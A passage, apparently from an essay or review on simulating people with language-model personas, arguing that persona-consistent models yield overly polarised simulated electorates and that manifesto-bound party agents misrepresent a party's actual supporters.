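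The gap between consistency and fidelity can widen when many personas make up a population. Harry and Feng cite a study by Xiao and colleagues in which the models that stuck most closely to their individual personas produced the most polarised populations. A campaign that simulated an electorate with such models might conclude that hardly anyone was open to persuasion.

Van Mulders and colleagues' agents raise a related problem, because a manifesto records what a party's leaders agreed to promise. Many of the party's voters will disagree with some of those promises or care little about them. An agent that never departs from the manifesto may be a reasonable model of a negotiator under instructions, but a poor model of the party's supporters. Training a model of the supporters would require conversations in which they argue with people who disagree, along with a record of what each of them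 thought before and after.
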